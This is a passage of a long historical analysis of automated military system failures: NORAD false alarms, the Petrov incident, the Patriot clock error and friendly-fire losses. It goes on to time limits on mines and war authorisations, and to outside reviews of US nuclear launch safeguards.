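The duty officer at the Pentagon called a threat assessment conference mainly to make sure everyone knew there was no threat. Calling one automatically required the Pacific Command's airborne command post to prepare for take-off, and the aircraft left the ground after NORAD's commander had confirmed that nothing was wrong. Staff were following a checklist based on the assumption that such a conference meant danger.

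Investigators traced the false numbers to a failed chip, worth 46 cents, in the equipment that prepared NORAD's outgoing messages. NORAD constantly sent messages to the other command posts to check that the lines worked. These had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros in the spaces for the number of missiles. The chip replaced some zeros with twos at random, which turned line checks into warnings of 2 or 200 missiles and caused a nuclear alert. NORAD had no display of what it was sending and no adequate check that outgoing messages matched the data from the sensors.

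NORAD ran the system in the same configuration to find the fault, and on 6 June the alarm recurred. Bomber crews started their engines again. The White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), a memorandum written that day, records that officers handled the alarm without a threat assessment conference. In July the secretary of defense, Harold Brown, told President Carter that NORAD had been unable to make the suspected chip fail again in tests. The diagnosis was therefore only probable, but the remedies did not depend on it. NORAD changed the line checks so that they no longer resembled warnings, added a display of outgoing messages and wrote programs to check each message for errors. SAC told its duty officer, under most conditions, to compare NORAD's report with data directly from the sensors before alerting the bombers.

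The best-known story about these alarms may have the wrong date. Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, took a call at three in the morning reporting 250 Soviet missiles, then another reporting 2,200. He was about a minute from telephoning the president when he learned in a third call that other warning systems showed no attack. The National Security Archive placed this in November 1979, while Kimball (2019) dates it to 3 June 1980. The June date fits better because the alarm that night began at 2:26 a.m., and a chip that turned zeros into twos could easily produce the figure 2,200. The November date probably comes from the memoirs of Robert Gates, a former official, who attributes the alarm to an exercise tape.

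Opinions differ on how dangerous the alarms were. Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had not come close to nuclear war, because people had evaluated the data correctly at each step. GAO officials testified in 1985 that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". The political scientist Scott Sagan argues, in work summarised by the National Security Archive, that officers might have gone further if the alarms had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a crisis. The senators' account is persuasive for the two days they studied, but they could not show that the same people would have been as calm during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962.

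Hart and Goldwater also warned that false alarms could hinder the response to a real attack. Officers at the command posts remained somewhat confused even after deciding that the data were false. If stray data had come just before a real attack, they might have been looking for a computer fault when the missiles appeared. Too many false alarms can therefore weaken positive control as well as negative control.

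New equipment did not quickly solve the problem. GAO told Congress in 1985 that conditions were generally similar to those it had found four years earlier. GAO's *Software Challenges in Mission-Critical DOD Systems* reported that a later upgrade at Cheyenne Mountain was expected eight years late.

### Sunlight on clouds, September 1983

On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite warning system that PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* calls "newly inaugurated" falsely reported that the United States had launched one missile and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty at the command centre near Moscow, had to decide whether to report the warning to his superiors as a real attack.

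The satellite system had misidentified sunlight on high clouds as the flames of rocket engines. The satellites viewed the American missile fields at a shallow angle so that a rising rocket would stand out against dark space. Near the autumn equinox, the sun, the clouds and a satellite lined up so that bright reflections reached the sensor. The sensor detected a real signal, but the program attributed it to the wrong source, as the program at Thule had in 1960.

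Petrov doubted that the United States would start a nuclear war with only five missiles, so he judged the alarm false and waited for other evidence of an attack, which never came. His reasoning was sound, but it also depended on an assumption about what an attack would look like. An officer who expects hundreds of missiles may dismiss a real strike with five, and that expectation can become outdated if an enemy adopts plans for limited strikes.

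Operators of a system that has run for twenty years have seen it under the same seasonal conditions twenty times and have learned which alarms to distrust. A replacement system has to handle unusual conditions for the first time while it is already on duty.

### Patriot at Dhahran, February 1991

The Patriot failure at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, is the clearest documented case of old software used in a new role. Patriot is a mobile system that uses a radar, a computer and guided missiles to shoot down airborne targets. According to GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), Patriot's designers expected it to operate in Europe against Soviet aircraft and cruise missiles flying at up to about 1,500 miles an hour. They also expected crews to keep moving to avoid detection, so a battery would run for only a few hours in one place. The computer was a 1970s design that could do arithmetic with only limited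 precision.

In the 1991 Gulf War, the U.S. Army used Patriot against Iraqi Scuds, ballistic missiles with a speed of about 3,750 miles an hour. Batteries sat in fixed positions to protect airfields and cities, and crews left them running for days. On 25 February, the battery guarding the air base at Dhahran had been on for more than 100 hours when a Scud approached. The system failed to track the missile and did not fire. The Scud hit a barracks and killed 28 American soldiers. The Los Angeles Times' *Computer Blamed for Patriot Failure* reported 97 wounded.

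#### How the clock error grew

After the radar first detects a possible Scud, the computer uses the missile's speed and the time between observations to predict where it should be at the next scan. The radar then processes only the signals from a small region around that position, called the range gate. The system confirms and follows the target if it appears there, but fails to track the missile if the gate is in the wrong place.

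The computer counted time in tenths of a second and had to multiply the count by 0.1 to get seconds. It stored numbers in binary, as sums of halves, quarters, eighths and so on. One tenth has no exact binary form, just as one third has no exact decimal form. It begins 0.000110011001100… and the pattern never ends. The 24-bit storage space held 23 digits after the point, so the computer cut off the rest. As Skeel explains in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile*, the stored value was

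0.1 × (1 − 2⁻²⁰)

This was too small by about 0.000000095, or roughly one part in a million. Over 100 hours the clock counted 3,600,000 tenths of a second, which made the total error

3,600,000 × 0.1 × 2⁻²⁰ ≈ 0.3433 seconds

GAO calculated the effect for several running times.

| Hours running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
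| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 72 | 0.2472 | 494 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

The distances imply a Scud speed of about 2,000 metres a second. At the 3,750 miles an hour that GAO gives elsewhere, the shift after 100 hours would be about 575 metres. At either speed, the shift was far too large for Patriot to track a Scud. Army officials said that tracking would fail once the gate had shifted by 50 percent, which would happen after about 20 hours. If the 137-metre shift at 20 hours was half the gate's depth, the whole gate was about 275 metres deep, and after 100 hours it had moved by two and a half times its depth.

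#### Why an old error became dangerous

Skeel, a computer scientist, noticed a puzzle in GAO's account. Tracking depends on the time between two radar pulses, not on the time since someone switched the system on, so if the computer had made the same tiny error in both readings, subtracting one from the other would have cancelled nearly all of it.

Skeel found that an improvement had stopped the errors from cancelling. When the Army adapted Patriot to fast ballistic missiles, programmers added a more accurate routine for converting the clock time. The program needed it in about half a dozen places, but the programmers did not insert it in all of them. The computer could therefore subtract an old, inaccurate reading from a new, accurate one.

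If the computer had used the old method for two pulses exactly one second apart after 100 hours, it would have calculated an interval of almost exactly one second. With the old method for the earlier pulse and the new one for the later, it would have calculated 1.3433 seconds. It would then have looked for the Scud more than half a kilometre too far along its path, where the missile would be about a third of a second later.

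Skeel does not name his sources, and GAO does not mention the incomplete change. But his explanation fits GAO's figures and accounts for something that the drift alone cannot. If he is right, the original software might have tracked the Scud better after 100 hours than the partly improved version did. Testing the new routine alone would not have exposed the fault, because the routine was correct. Testers needed to run the whole system for as long as crews in the Gulf did.

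#### Two weeks between warning and failure

The Army learned of the problem two weeks before the attack. On 11 February its Patriot office in Alabama received Israeli data that showed a 20 percent shift after eight hours. Israeli commanders had collected the data by attaching recorders to their Patriots. American commanders had refused to use the same recorders because they feared that these might shut the system down unexpectedly, so they had no recorded evidence that their own batteries were losing accuracy.

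Army officials confirmed the error and released corrected software on 16 February, but they assumed that the Israeli experience was unusual and that other users did not run their batteries for eight hours at a time. Nobody used the Israeli figures to calculate when Patriot would stop tracking altogether, although the arithmetic is simple. A 20 percent shift after eight hours implies a 50 percent shift after 20 hours.

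On 21 February the office warned users that "very long run times" could shift the gate, but did not say how long was too long. Restarting the system took 60 to 90 seconds and reset the clock, so an instruction to restart every few hours could have kept the error small until the new software arrived. The software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack. Officials blamed the delay on the difficulty of arranging wartime transport.

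A correct clock might not have saved the soldiers. An accurate range gate would have given the battery a chance to fire, but the missiles could still have missed. GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1992) found that two main documents did not support the project manager's claim that Patriot had succeeded against 70 percent of the Scuds.

### Patriot and friendly aircraft, 2003

By the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the Army had improved Patriot's ability to hit ballistic missiles, but the system was now shooting down friendly aircraft. On 23 March a battery near the Kuwaiti border shot down a British Tornado returning to base, killing both crew members, Kevin Main and David Williams. On 2 April Patriot missiles destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Nathan White.

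A British military board of inquiry, whose findings the Ministry of Defence published in 2004, examined the loss of the Tornado. Patriot's software had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The classification rules covered the many such missiles available worldwide. The board thought the rules should have been much narrower and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have. Broad rules make sense if a battery may have to fight anywhere, but they raise the chance that the software will misclassify a descending friendly aircraft as a missile.

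The battery's identification check should have caught the mistake, but the Tornado did not answer the coded radio signal that friendly aircraft are supposed to answer automatically. The board concluded that the aircraft's equipment had probably failed. The battery's full communications equipment was still in transit, so the crew could not see what was happening in the wider airspace. They had about a minute to decide and had been trained to react quickly and trust the system. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

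The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reached similar conclusions about Patriot as a whole, according to a 2005 summary of its report. It judged that Patriot had performed well against missiles, but that the identification equipment had worked poorly, as it had in earlier exercises, and that batteries did not get enough information from other radars. The panel also criticised Patriot's largely automatic operation. This suited a heavy missile attack, in which people would be too slow, but the crews in Iraq faced few missiles and many friendly aircraft. The panel recommended giving operators more control.

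By the panel's figures, Patriot engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles during the main fighting, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. Patriot made two fatal errors, shooting down about one friendly aircraft for every four or five missiles it engaged. That was only about one error per 20,000 sorties, a rate that might look excellent in a laboratory. A test with equal numbers of missiles and aircraft would have given a misleading impression of the risk, even if it had measured the software's accuracy correctly.

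### Why some checks worked

A mismatch between the conditions engineers had planned for and those crews met explains most of these failures better than the age of the systems does. The Thule radar and the Soviet satellites were new, and NORAD's 427M computers had come into use in the same year as the exercise-data alarm. Only Patriot was running software from an earlier generation, and even there a recent change probably made the old error dangerous. Learned systems are also prone to failure when conditions differ from those their engineers planned for.

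Nuclear warning staff had an advantage over the Patriot crews because in 1979 and 1980 they could consult satellites and radars whose data had not passed through the faulty equipment. The officers who shot down the Tornado could have withheld fire, but they had little independent evidence and little time to seek it, and their training encouraged automation bias.

False alarms are also easier to discover than missed attacks. When bomber crews start their engines because of a false alarm, there is a record of it and people investigate. At Dhahran, the battery failed to track an incoming Scud, and until the missile arrived, its crew had no obvious sign that the gate was in the wrong place. The history of nuclear warning may therefore give a lopsided view of the systems' faults. It includes many false alarms, but no nuclear missile attack has tested whether the same systems would miss a real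 one.

In several cases people knew about the weakness in advance. NORAD had asked for a separate test computer before November 1979, the Army had Israel's measurements before Dhahran, and exercises had exposed Patriot's identification problems before 2003. These warnings came from people who had watched how crews used the systems, not from the systems themselves, and their superiors either did not pay for a remedy or did not deliver one in time.

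## Weapons and authorisations with an end date, 1907 to 2026

The corrected Patriot software reached Dhahran a day late because the remedy depended on people noticing a fault, fixing it and delivering the fix. Another approach is to set an end date in advance, so that a weapon stops working or a permission lapses unless someone renews it. Governments first tried this with mines. A mine is about the simplest automated weapon there is. It has one sensor and one rule, to explode when something touches the trigger or comes near it, and it can still explode decades after the war has ended.

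### The one-hour rule of 1907

In 1907 a peace conference at The Hague wrote rules for sea mines that explode when a ship strikes them. The delegates wanted to protect peaceful shipping but thought a complete ban impossible. Under the *Hague Convention VIII relative to the Laying of Automatic Submarine Contact Mines* (1907), the time limit depends on the type of mine:

- An unanchored mine must become harmless at most one hour after the person who laid it ceases to control it.
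- An anchored mine must become harmless as soon as it breaks loose from its mooring.
- An anchored mine that stays in place has no fixed limit. The states at war promise to do their utmost to make it harmless "within a limited time", and to announce the danger zone if they stop watching it, once military needs allow.

The convention also had a seven-year term, after which it would continue unless a state gave notice to leave. Its members promised to reopen the question of mines six months before the term ended. The convention took effect on 26 January 1910, so the review fell due in July 1916, during the First World War. The third peace conference, which might have settled the matter earlier, never met, and the 1907 text remained in force unrevised.

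Hague Convention VIII of 1907 still covers only contact mines, not influence mines, which react to a ship's magnetism or noise. It applies only if every state in a war has joined it. A legal study, *1907 Hague Convention VIII*, concludes that the convention has never strictly applied in any war, although it has influenced customary law, the unwritten rules that bind states through long practice.

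Drifting mines are still a problem. Iran mined the Strait of Hormuz in March 2026, during its war with the United States and Israel, and agreed to reopen the strait under a ceasefire in April. NDTV's *Iran Unable To Reopen Hormuz As It Lost Track Of Mines* reports a claim by American officials that Iran could not find all the mines and had laid some in a way that let them drift. The officials spoke for one side in the war, but the UN's shipping agency estimated in June that about 80 mines lay in the usual shipping lanes, according to gCaptain's *IMO Estimates There Are 80 Mines in Hormuz’s Shipping Lanes* (2026). By November Iran's Revolutionary Guards were claiming almost daily that ships had hit mines, but naval experts doubted this, according to *Iran exaggerates Hormuz sea mine threat but uses fear to tighten grip* (Stickings and Watkins, 2026). Captains may avoid a channel long after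 its last mine has failed if nobody knows where the mines are or whether they still work.

### The limits in the 1996 protocol

Governments set numerical limits for land mines in 1996, in an agreement reproduced in UNMAS's *Amended Protocol II*. The agreement took effect in December 1998 and, according to the United Nations' *Protocol on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Mines*, has 106 members. It requires a self-destruction mechanism, which blows the mine up after a set time, and a back-up self-deactivation mechanism, in which a part the mine needs to work, such as a battery, runs out permanently.

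No more than 10 percent of activated mines may fail to self-destruct within 30 days of being laid. With the back-up included, no more than one in 1,000 may still function as a mine after 120 days. The table applies these limits to a field of 10,000 activated mines.

| Time since laying | Most that may remain unexploded | Most that may still work as mines |
|---|---|---|
| Before 30 days | 10,000 | 10,000 |
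| After 30 days | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| After 120 days | 1,000 | 10 |

If the first mechanism fails in 10 percent of mines, the back-up has to disable 99 percent of those mines to meet the second limit (0.10 × 0.01 = 0.001). Testing the batteries on ordinary mines would not prove this, because the two mechanisms can fail together. For example, cold might stop a timing circuit and also make the battery drain more slowly.

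The 990 deactivated mines would still contain explosive. A clearance team could not tell from the outside which ten still worked, so it would have to treat all 1,000 as live. Some mines also have an anti-handling device, which explodes when someone moves the mine. The protocol prohibits states from using a self-deactivating mine if this device can keep working after the mine has deactivated.

These limits apply to anti-personnel mines, which a person sets off, when aircraft or artillery scatter them or troops lay them by hand outside a marked area. A hand-laid mine inside an area that soldiers fence, mark and watch needs no timer, so its safety depends on somebody maintaining the fence. States could postpone the rule on hand-laid mines for up to nine years for old stock, and Belarus did so in 2004, according to the Dutch treaty database Verdragenbank. For scattered anti-vehicle mines, the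 protocol requires self-destruction or a similar mechanism only "to the extent feasible". A paper held by UNODA, the UN disarmament office, from the 2006 talks on stricter rules lists "active life" among the most controversial issues. Those talks ended without an agreement.

### Self-destructing mines in Kuwait

The best evidence on how self-destructing mines work in war comes from the 1991 Gulf War, where American forces reported using about 118,000 of them, set to last four hours, 48 hours or 15 days. The Pentagon claimed that only one in 10,000 would fail to self-destruct, and that the batteries in those would run out within 120 days. At that rate, about 12 mines should have remained. A contractor that cleared one of seven sectors of the Kuwaiti battlefield reported finding 1,977, according to GAO's *Military Operations* (2002).

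If the reported total is right, at least 1.7 percent of the mines failed to self-destruct. The next table shows how many of 10,000 mines would remain at that rate and at other failure rates in GAO's report.

| Basis of the estimate | Failure rate | Left over from 10,000 mines |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon claim | 0.01% | 1 |
| Finds in one Kuwaiti sector | At least 1.7% | At least 168 |
| Army field manual, 1998 | 2–5% | 200–500 |
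| Army study of one antitank type, 2000 | Over 7% or over 10%, depending on the fuze | Over 700 or over 1,000 |

The Department of Defense replied that GAO had relied on assertion and speculation. The contractor did count 746 antitank mines of a type that American forces had recorded firing only 432 times. Either the contractor misidentified some of them or the forces used more mines than they recorded, in which case the true failure rate could be lower. But a Pentagon project manager who had visited the clearance thought its records thorough and accurate, and the department gave GAO no alternative figures. The Army's manual also contradicts the claimed rate of one in 10,000.

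The Pentagon based its confidence on tests of almost 67,000 mines at a proving ground over 14 years, which left no live mines. With no failures in that many trials, the true failure rate under the same conditions is very probably below one in 20,000. Battlefields are less uniform, and the Army warned in its manuals that the mines became less reliable on sand, snow, hillsides and hard surfaces. As with Patriot, good results in one setting were a poor guide to performance in another.

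The protocol allows 10 percent of mines to fail to self-destruct, so most of the failure rates in the table would still satisfy it. The mines fell far short of their maker's promise but did not clearly break this limit, which was set later. It is unknown whether they would have met the 120-day limit, because nobody tested how many of the 1,977 mines found still worked. That limit allows 1 in 1,000 to still work, or 118 of the 118,000, so the mines would have failed it if more than about 6 percent of those found were live. Some of the contractor's staff believed they had seen leftover mines explode with no apparent trigger more than a year after the war, perhaps because of the heat. If they were right, a mine with a dead battery can still kill, even though it no longer functions as a mine in the protocol's sense.

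A failure rate alone can also exaggerate the danger. In another American test, 66 of 564 mines failed in some way, but only one became a dud that could still explode. Most of GAO's other figures don't separate harmless failures from dangerous ones.

Mines with self-destruct timers remain dangerous until they expire, even when the timers work. In March 2026, images from a village near Shiraz, in southern Iran, appeared to show American Gator antitank mines, one of the types used in 1991. CBS News could not verify the images for its report *U.S. appears to drop anti-tank mines in Iranian village near Shiraz*, and the American command declined to comment. Iranian state television said that several people had died. A specialist at Human Rights Watch pointed out that the self-destruct timer was a hazard because a mine could explode hours or days later beside someone who did not know it was there.

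### The 1997 ban and five withdrawals

The Mine Ban Treaty of 1997 forbids its members to use, make, stockpile or transfer anti-personnel mines, even those that self-destruct. During the final negotiations, the United States sought an exception for self-destructing anti-personnel mines packed together with antitank mines. The other governments refused, and the United States did not join.

The text, reprinted in the National Academies Press' *The Ottawa Convention and Amended Protocol II*, does not explain the refusal, but its preamble suggests two reasons for a complete ban. The first is that mines harm people for years after soldiers lay them, though a reliable timer would reduce that harm. The second is that armies must distinguish civilians from combatants, which a mine cannot do while it is active, even if it has a timer. Campaigners also feared that an exception would let rich countries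 keep their advanced mines while poorer ones gave up theirs. A complete ban is also easier to check, because an inspector who finds a stockpile does not need to know how well the timers work.

Supporters of self-destructing mines also had a reasonable case. Most of the lasting harm came from old mines without timers, and a rule that armies would accept might have saved more lives than a ban that the largest military powers rejected. The evidence from Kuwait weakens this argument but does not refute it, because even timers with a 5 percent failure rate leave far fewer mines behind than no timers.

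The Mine Ban Treaty has no end date, so a member that wants to leave must give six months' notice. If it is at war when the notice runs out, it stays bound until the war ends. In March 2025 the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended leaving. Their reason, according to Liang (2025) in *Poland, Baltic States to Exit Landmine Ban Treaty*, was that the threat to NATO members bordering Russia and Belarus had grown significantly. Finland also decided to leave. The three Baltic withdrawals took effect on 27 December 2025, Finland's on 10 January 2026 and Poland's on 20 February. Abramson (2026), in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*, calls this the largest number of exits from any humanitarian disarmament treaty. Sandboxx's *Poland withdraws from anti-personnel mine treaty in response to Russian aggression* reports that Ukraine also plans to leave, but the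 rule on states at war should delay its exit.

The ministers were in effect arguing that the ban rested on an outdated assumption about Russia. Finland and Poland had each destroyed about a million mines or more by 2016. Brussels Signal (2025) reports that Lithuania now plans to make new ones with Finland. Opponents accept that the threat is real but disagree with leaving the ban. Human Rights Watch's *Five European States Withdraw from Mine Ban Treaty* (2025) argues that the decision needlessly endangers civilians, and an article on ReliefWeb calls the military advantage marginal and notes the lack of debate about how to fence new minefields.

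All five countries still belong to the 1996 protocol, so its time limits are once again the main restriction on any anti-personnel mines they lay. Those limits might not apply to a permanent minefield along a border, because hand-laid mines inside marked areas need no timer. The United States has also loosened its policy. In December 2025 the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, signed a memorandum reversing earlier limits on mine use, according to *'Heinous Weapons'*, a Common Dreams article critical of the change.

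### American permission for war

Laws that authorise war can also outlast their purpose. In October 2002 Congress authorised President George W. Bush to use force against "the continuing threat posed by Iraq". The law had no end date. American troops overthrew Saddam Hussein's government the next year, but later presidents kept citing it. The Heritage Foundation's *Repeal the 1991 and 2002 Gulf and Iraq War Authorizations* quotes a report in which the Obama administration relied on the law to fight Islamic State, even while signalling that it wanted the law repealed. President Trump cited it in 2020 to justify the drone strike that killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani.

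Congress took six years to repeal the 2002 authorisation. Roll Call's *Congress inches toward reclaiming war powers with AUMF repeals* (2025) reports that the House of Representatives voted for repeal in 2019, 2020, 2021 and 2022, and the Senate in 2023, but none of these measures became law. In 2025 both chambers put repeal into the annual defence bill, which Trump signed on 18 December. The bill also repealed the authorisation for the 1991 Gulf War, which had lasted 34 years. The Office of Rep. Chip Roy's *Rep. Roy Celebrates the Repeal of the 1991, 2002 Authorizations* (2025) quotes the Republican congressman, who worked on the repeal, complaining of outdated authorisations that stay in force "sometimes for decades".

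The broader authorisation that Congress passed after the attacks of 11 September 2001 also has no end date and is still in force. Bomboy (2026), in *Looking Back*, cites a count that presidents had acted under it in at least 22 countries by 2021, the year American forces left Afghanistan. More recently, officials have cited it for strikes in Nigeria. A bill introduced in December 2025 would end it 240 days after becoming law, but has not advanced in the House.

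### Who has to act

If Congress and the president disagree or do nothing, an open-ended authorisation stays in force, while one with an end date lapses. Repealing an open-ended authorisation requires a vote by both chambers and the president's signature, or two-thirds of each chamber to override a veto, so a president can keep it with the support of just over a third of one chamber. Either chamber or the president could let an authorisation with an end date lapse by refusing to renew it. The 2002 law might not have been renewed if it had come up for a vote in 2019, though some members who voted for a repeal that was unlikely to pass might have hesitated if a lapse had been certain.

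Expiry dates also have drawbacks. Legislators may renew a permission every year without reading it, and an enemy who knows the date can wait for it. A short term can force a vote during a military campaign, when legislators who doubt the policy may be reluctant to cut off support for troops in the field.

People can also dispute whether a legal time limit has run out. The War Powers Resolution of 1973 gives a president 60 days to end hostilities that Congress has not authorised. The Trump administration did not rely on the 2001 law for its war with Iran, so the limit should have applied. The administration maintained that hostilities had "terminated" in April 2026, then told Congress in July that they had resumed, according to CBS News' *Senate Democrats block must-pass defense policy bill over Iran war objections*. In June both chambers had voted to direct the president to withdraw, for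 the first time since 1973, as Zengerle (2026) reports in *US Senate joins House in voting to halt Iran war*. So even with a time limit, opponents of the war needed a majority to stop it. Unlike a mine's battery, which runs down by itself, a legal deadline needs someone independent of the president to decide when it has passed.

### Expiry and nuclear deterrence

Ending a permission automatically is harder for nuclear forces. If a mine expires too early, soldiers can lay another or guard the gap. If a country's ability to retaliate lapsed, even for a day, an enemy who knew might have a reason to attack. The attack that the orders were written for might also kill everyone entitled to renew them.

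The Hague rule requires drifting mines to become harmless within an hour after the person who laid them loses control of them, whereas loss of contact is one of the conditions for action under Eisenhower's advance orders and in Perimeter. Eisenhower's orders would not have served their purpose if a commander's authority had expired an hour after he lost touch with Washington. Any end date for such orders would have to follow the calendar in peacetime and not depend on whether the communication links were working.

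A delegation of launch authority could expire without affecting the weapons or the president's own authority. Suppose an advance order lasts twelve months and the president has to confirm or replace it by the end of the ninth month. The order would still be valid if a surprise attack came in the tenth month, and officials would have three months to notice a missed renewal before the order expired. If nobody renewed it, commanders would lose their advance permission, but the president and any lawful successor could still order a launch. The remaining risk is an attack after the lapse that kills the president and every successor.

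Britain's letters of last resort and the yearly change of Minuteman codes already force renewal without leaving a gap.

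## Government reviews of nuclear safeguards, 1990 to 2026

Yearly code changes and new letters of last resort require someone to renew a safeguard, but not to consider whether it is still the right one. Routine inspections have the same limit because they check whether crews follow the rules, while outside reviewers can question the rules themselves. An inspector who found the code wheels at zero in a Minuteman launch centre in 1973 would have passed the crew, because the manual required that setting. No equipment test would have exposed the fault in the advance launch orders that President Johnson's advisers corrected in 1968.

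Inspections can still be demanding. According to an article from the Naval Submarine League, an agency outside the Navy evaluates the communications of every missile-submarine patrol, and crews practise receiving and validating launch messages at sea. These checks show whether a valid order would get through, but they can't settle whether a crew should be able to launch without a code from shore. The Navy had won that argument for years before an outside committee reopened it in the early 1990s.

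### The Drell panel on warhead safety, 1990

In 1990 the armed services committees of Congress asked for an independent study of warhead safety, meaning the prevention of accidental nuclear explosions and accidents that scatter plutonium. A panel chaired by the physicist Sidney Drell published its findings that December in the House Armed Services Committee's *Nuclear Weapons Safety* (1990). The government had already taken one type of short-range missile off its alert bombers and begun modifying some nuclear artillery shells, so those steps did not result from the panel's work.

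The panel was most troubled by how long safety improvements had taken. A presidential task group had reported in 1985 that engineers knew by 1973 how to make the stockpile safer, but that the government did not start modifying weapons until 1984. Money was part of the reason, since the improvement programme gave priority to building new weapons, and older ones that fell short of current safety standards stayed in service while the military waited for replacements. The Energy Department had also gone more than three years without a permanent head of its weapons programme.

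The panel also found a conflict of interest. Two groups already examined each weapon's safety, but the service that used the weapon always chaired them, and most members usually reported to that service. An officer who pressed an objection might therefore damage his career. The panel proposed separate "Red Teams" to look for dangers that the designers had missed. Nobody who had helped develop a weapon could join its Red Team, and the team could take an unresolved dispute as far as the secretaries of defense and energy. In any dispute, the weapon's supporters would have to prove that it was safe, and a lack of evidence of danger would not be enough.

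The W88, a new warhead for the Trident II submarine missile, shows how a design decision can go out of date before production is finished. In 1983 its designers chose a conventional high explosive, which is likely to detonate in a violent fire or crash. Insensitive high explosive is safer but has only about two-thirds as much energy per pound, so it makes a warhead heavier. The designers also placed the warheads close to a rocket motor whose propellant could detonate. By 1990 engineers better understood how uncertain the accident estimates were, the Cold War was ending, and production had stopped because the factory that made the plutonium cores had shut. The panel thought this was a good time to decide whether to redesign the missile, but said the decision needed a broader study than its own.

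The panel could only advise, and its report shows what it recommended, not what the two departments later did. Earlier advice had mixed results. Congress created the Nuclear Weapons Council, which oversees the stockpile, after the 1985 task group proposed it, and officials added a safety committee about a year after another panel asked for one in 1988. New committees took a year or two to set up, while work on the weapons had taken eleven years to begin. The Drell panel did at least make the complaint public, withholding only its discussion of individual weapons and some supporting papers.

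### The Kirkpatrick committee

The Drell panel dealt mainly with accidents. The next review, by the Federal Advisory Committee on Nuclear Fail-Safe and Risk Reduction, examined who could use the weapons and whether the command system still suited the times. Secretary of Defense Dick Cheney set up the committee with strong support from Senator Sam Nunn, and Jeane Kirkpatrick, a former ambassador to the United Nations, chaired it. The committee was at work by November 1991 and reported in 1992.

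The Pentagon has released the final report with large parts blacked out. By 2012 it was listed on *Nuclear, Chemical and Biological Matters*, a page in the Pentagon's OSD/JS FOIA Library of documents released under freedom-of-information law. The most useful guide to the released text is the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Summary of the 1992 Final Report of the Federal Advisory Committee* (2026). Nunn co-chairs the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that campaigns for more such reviews, so it has an interest in presenting this one as a success. NTI nevertheless acknowledges in the summary how little anyone can confirm.

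Cheney gave the committee three tasks:

- to judge whether the command system could both prevent unauthorised use and carry out an authorised order promptly
- to look for better safeguards, including coded controls on weapons at sea and devices that could destroy any nuclear weapon after launch
- to find ways to reduce the risk of nuclear war through accident, misunderstanding, miscalculation, terrorism, an unexpected technical breakthrough or a deliberate act

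Three working groups covered security, technology and risk reduction. Five study groups examined policy, weapon systems, the command system, destruct devices and control devices in more detail. The committee heard from experts outside government, had red teams challenge its work and took account of members' disagreements with the study groups' results.

The committee started from the judgement that the threat of a massive surprise attack had virtually disappeared. It was more worried about the spread of nuclear weapons and a less predictable world. This judgement directly challenged the assumption behind the American launch procedure, which still gives a president only minutes to decide. The released text does not show whether the committee wanted to change that procedure. The committee also asked whether the complicated arrangements for overseeing the command system could respond to changing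 conditions, but its answer is not public.

Andreasen (2024) writes in *Avoiding Nuclear War Through Nuclear Failsafe* that the committee "authorized more than 50 steps". He worked on defence policy at the White House from 1993 to 2001, so he was well placed to know the number of steps, but an advisory committee had no power to authorise them. The public can trace the outcome of only a few of its proposals.

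| Subject | What the committee considered or proposed | Public evidence of the result |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons at sea | Coded control devices | The Navy fitted a version to all its missile submarines |
| Destruction after launch | Five types of device, for missiles and bombs | Almost none |
| Command system | Mostly classified | At least one official statement that the Pentagon clarified procedures for launch messages |
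| Russia | Shared launch warning, a common vocabulary for command terms, talks on deactivating forces early | Some of the committee's risk-reduction measures are in a Pentagon paper of November 1991, written before it reported |
| China | A wholly classified paragraph | None |

The 1991 paper makes it hard to tell whether the committee influenced the Pentagon or the Pentagon influenced the committee. NTI acknowledges that some of the ideas may simply have been common sense.

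Destruct devices would have addressed the problem that nobody can recall a missile. NTI lists the five options by name only, but two of the names suggest opposite designs. An "active enable" warhead would presumably stay harmless unless it received a signal in flight, so an enemy could defeat a proper retaliation by jamming the signal. An "active destruct" warhead would presumably work unless it received a signal to destroy itself, so an enemy could defeat the retaliation by stealing the code. Either design would strengthen negative control but somewhat weaken positive control. Nothing public suggests that the United States adopted either one, and this tradeoff may be the reason.

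### An outside code for missile submarines

Until October 1997 a missile submarine could launch without an unlocking code from outside. Mel Lyman, a retired Navy captain who managed a weapons-safety programme at the Applied Physics Laboratory, described the old procedure in an article for the Naval Submarine League. The crew checked the emergency action message against a sealed card, which two people had to guard together. If they matched and the message made sense in the circumstances, the captain announced over the loudspeakers that the release of nuclear weapons had been directed. The executive officer, the second in command, repeated this on a separate telephone circuit, and the weapons crew could act only after hearing both announcements.

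The Navy argued that submarines did not need a lock because a launch involved so many people. This argument is stronger for a submarine than for a two-person Minuteman crew, but the checks on a launch still all depended on the people on board.

The Kirkpatrick committee recommended locking one essential part of the launch system in a safe that the crew could not open until the combination arrived with the order. The Navy chose to lock up the captain's key. The design had to avoid delaying a launch, lengthening the emergency action message or changing equipment that Britain had bought with its own Trident missiles. It also had to let the crew still test and maintain the system, and jettison a missile in an emergency.

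In the finished system, the crew works out the safe's combination from a value in the launch message. Two groups from a shore team set the combination in advance, and each group knows only half of it. The safe has two locks with the same combination, and opening either one opens the door, so one jammed lock cannot block a valid order. Lyman says the device is not a PAL because it controls access to the launch system and does not lock individual warheads or missiles.

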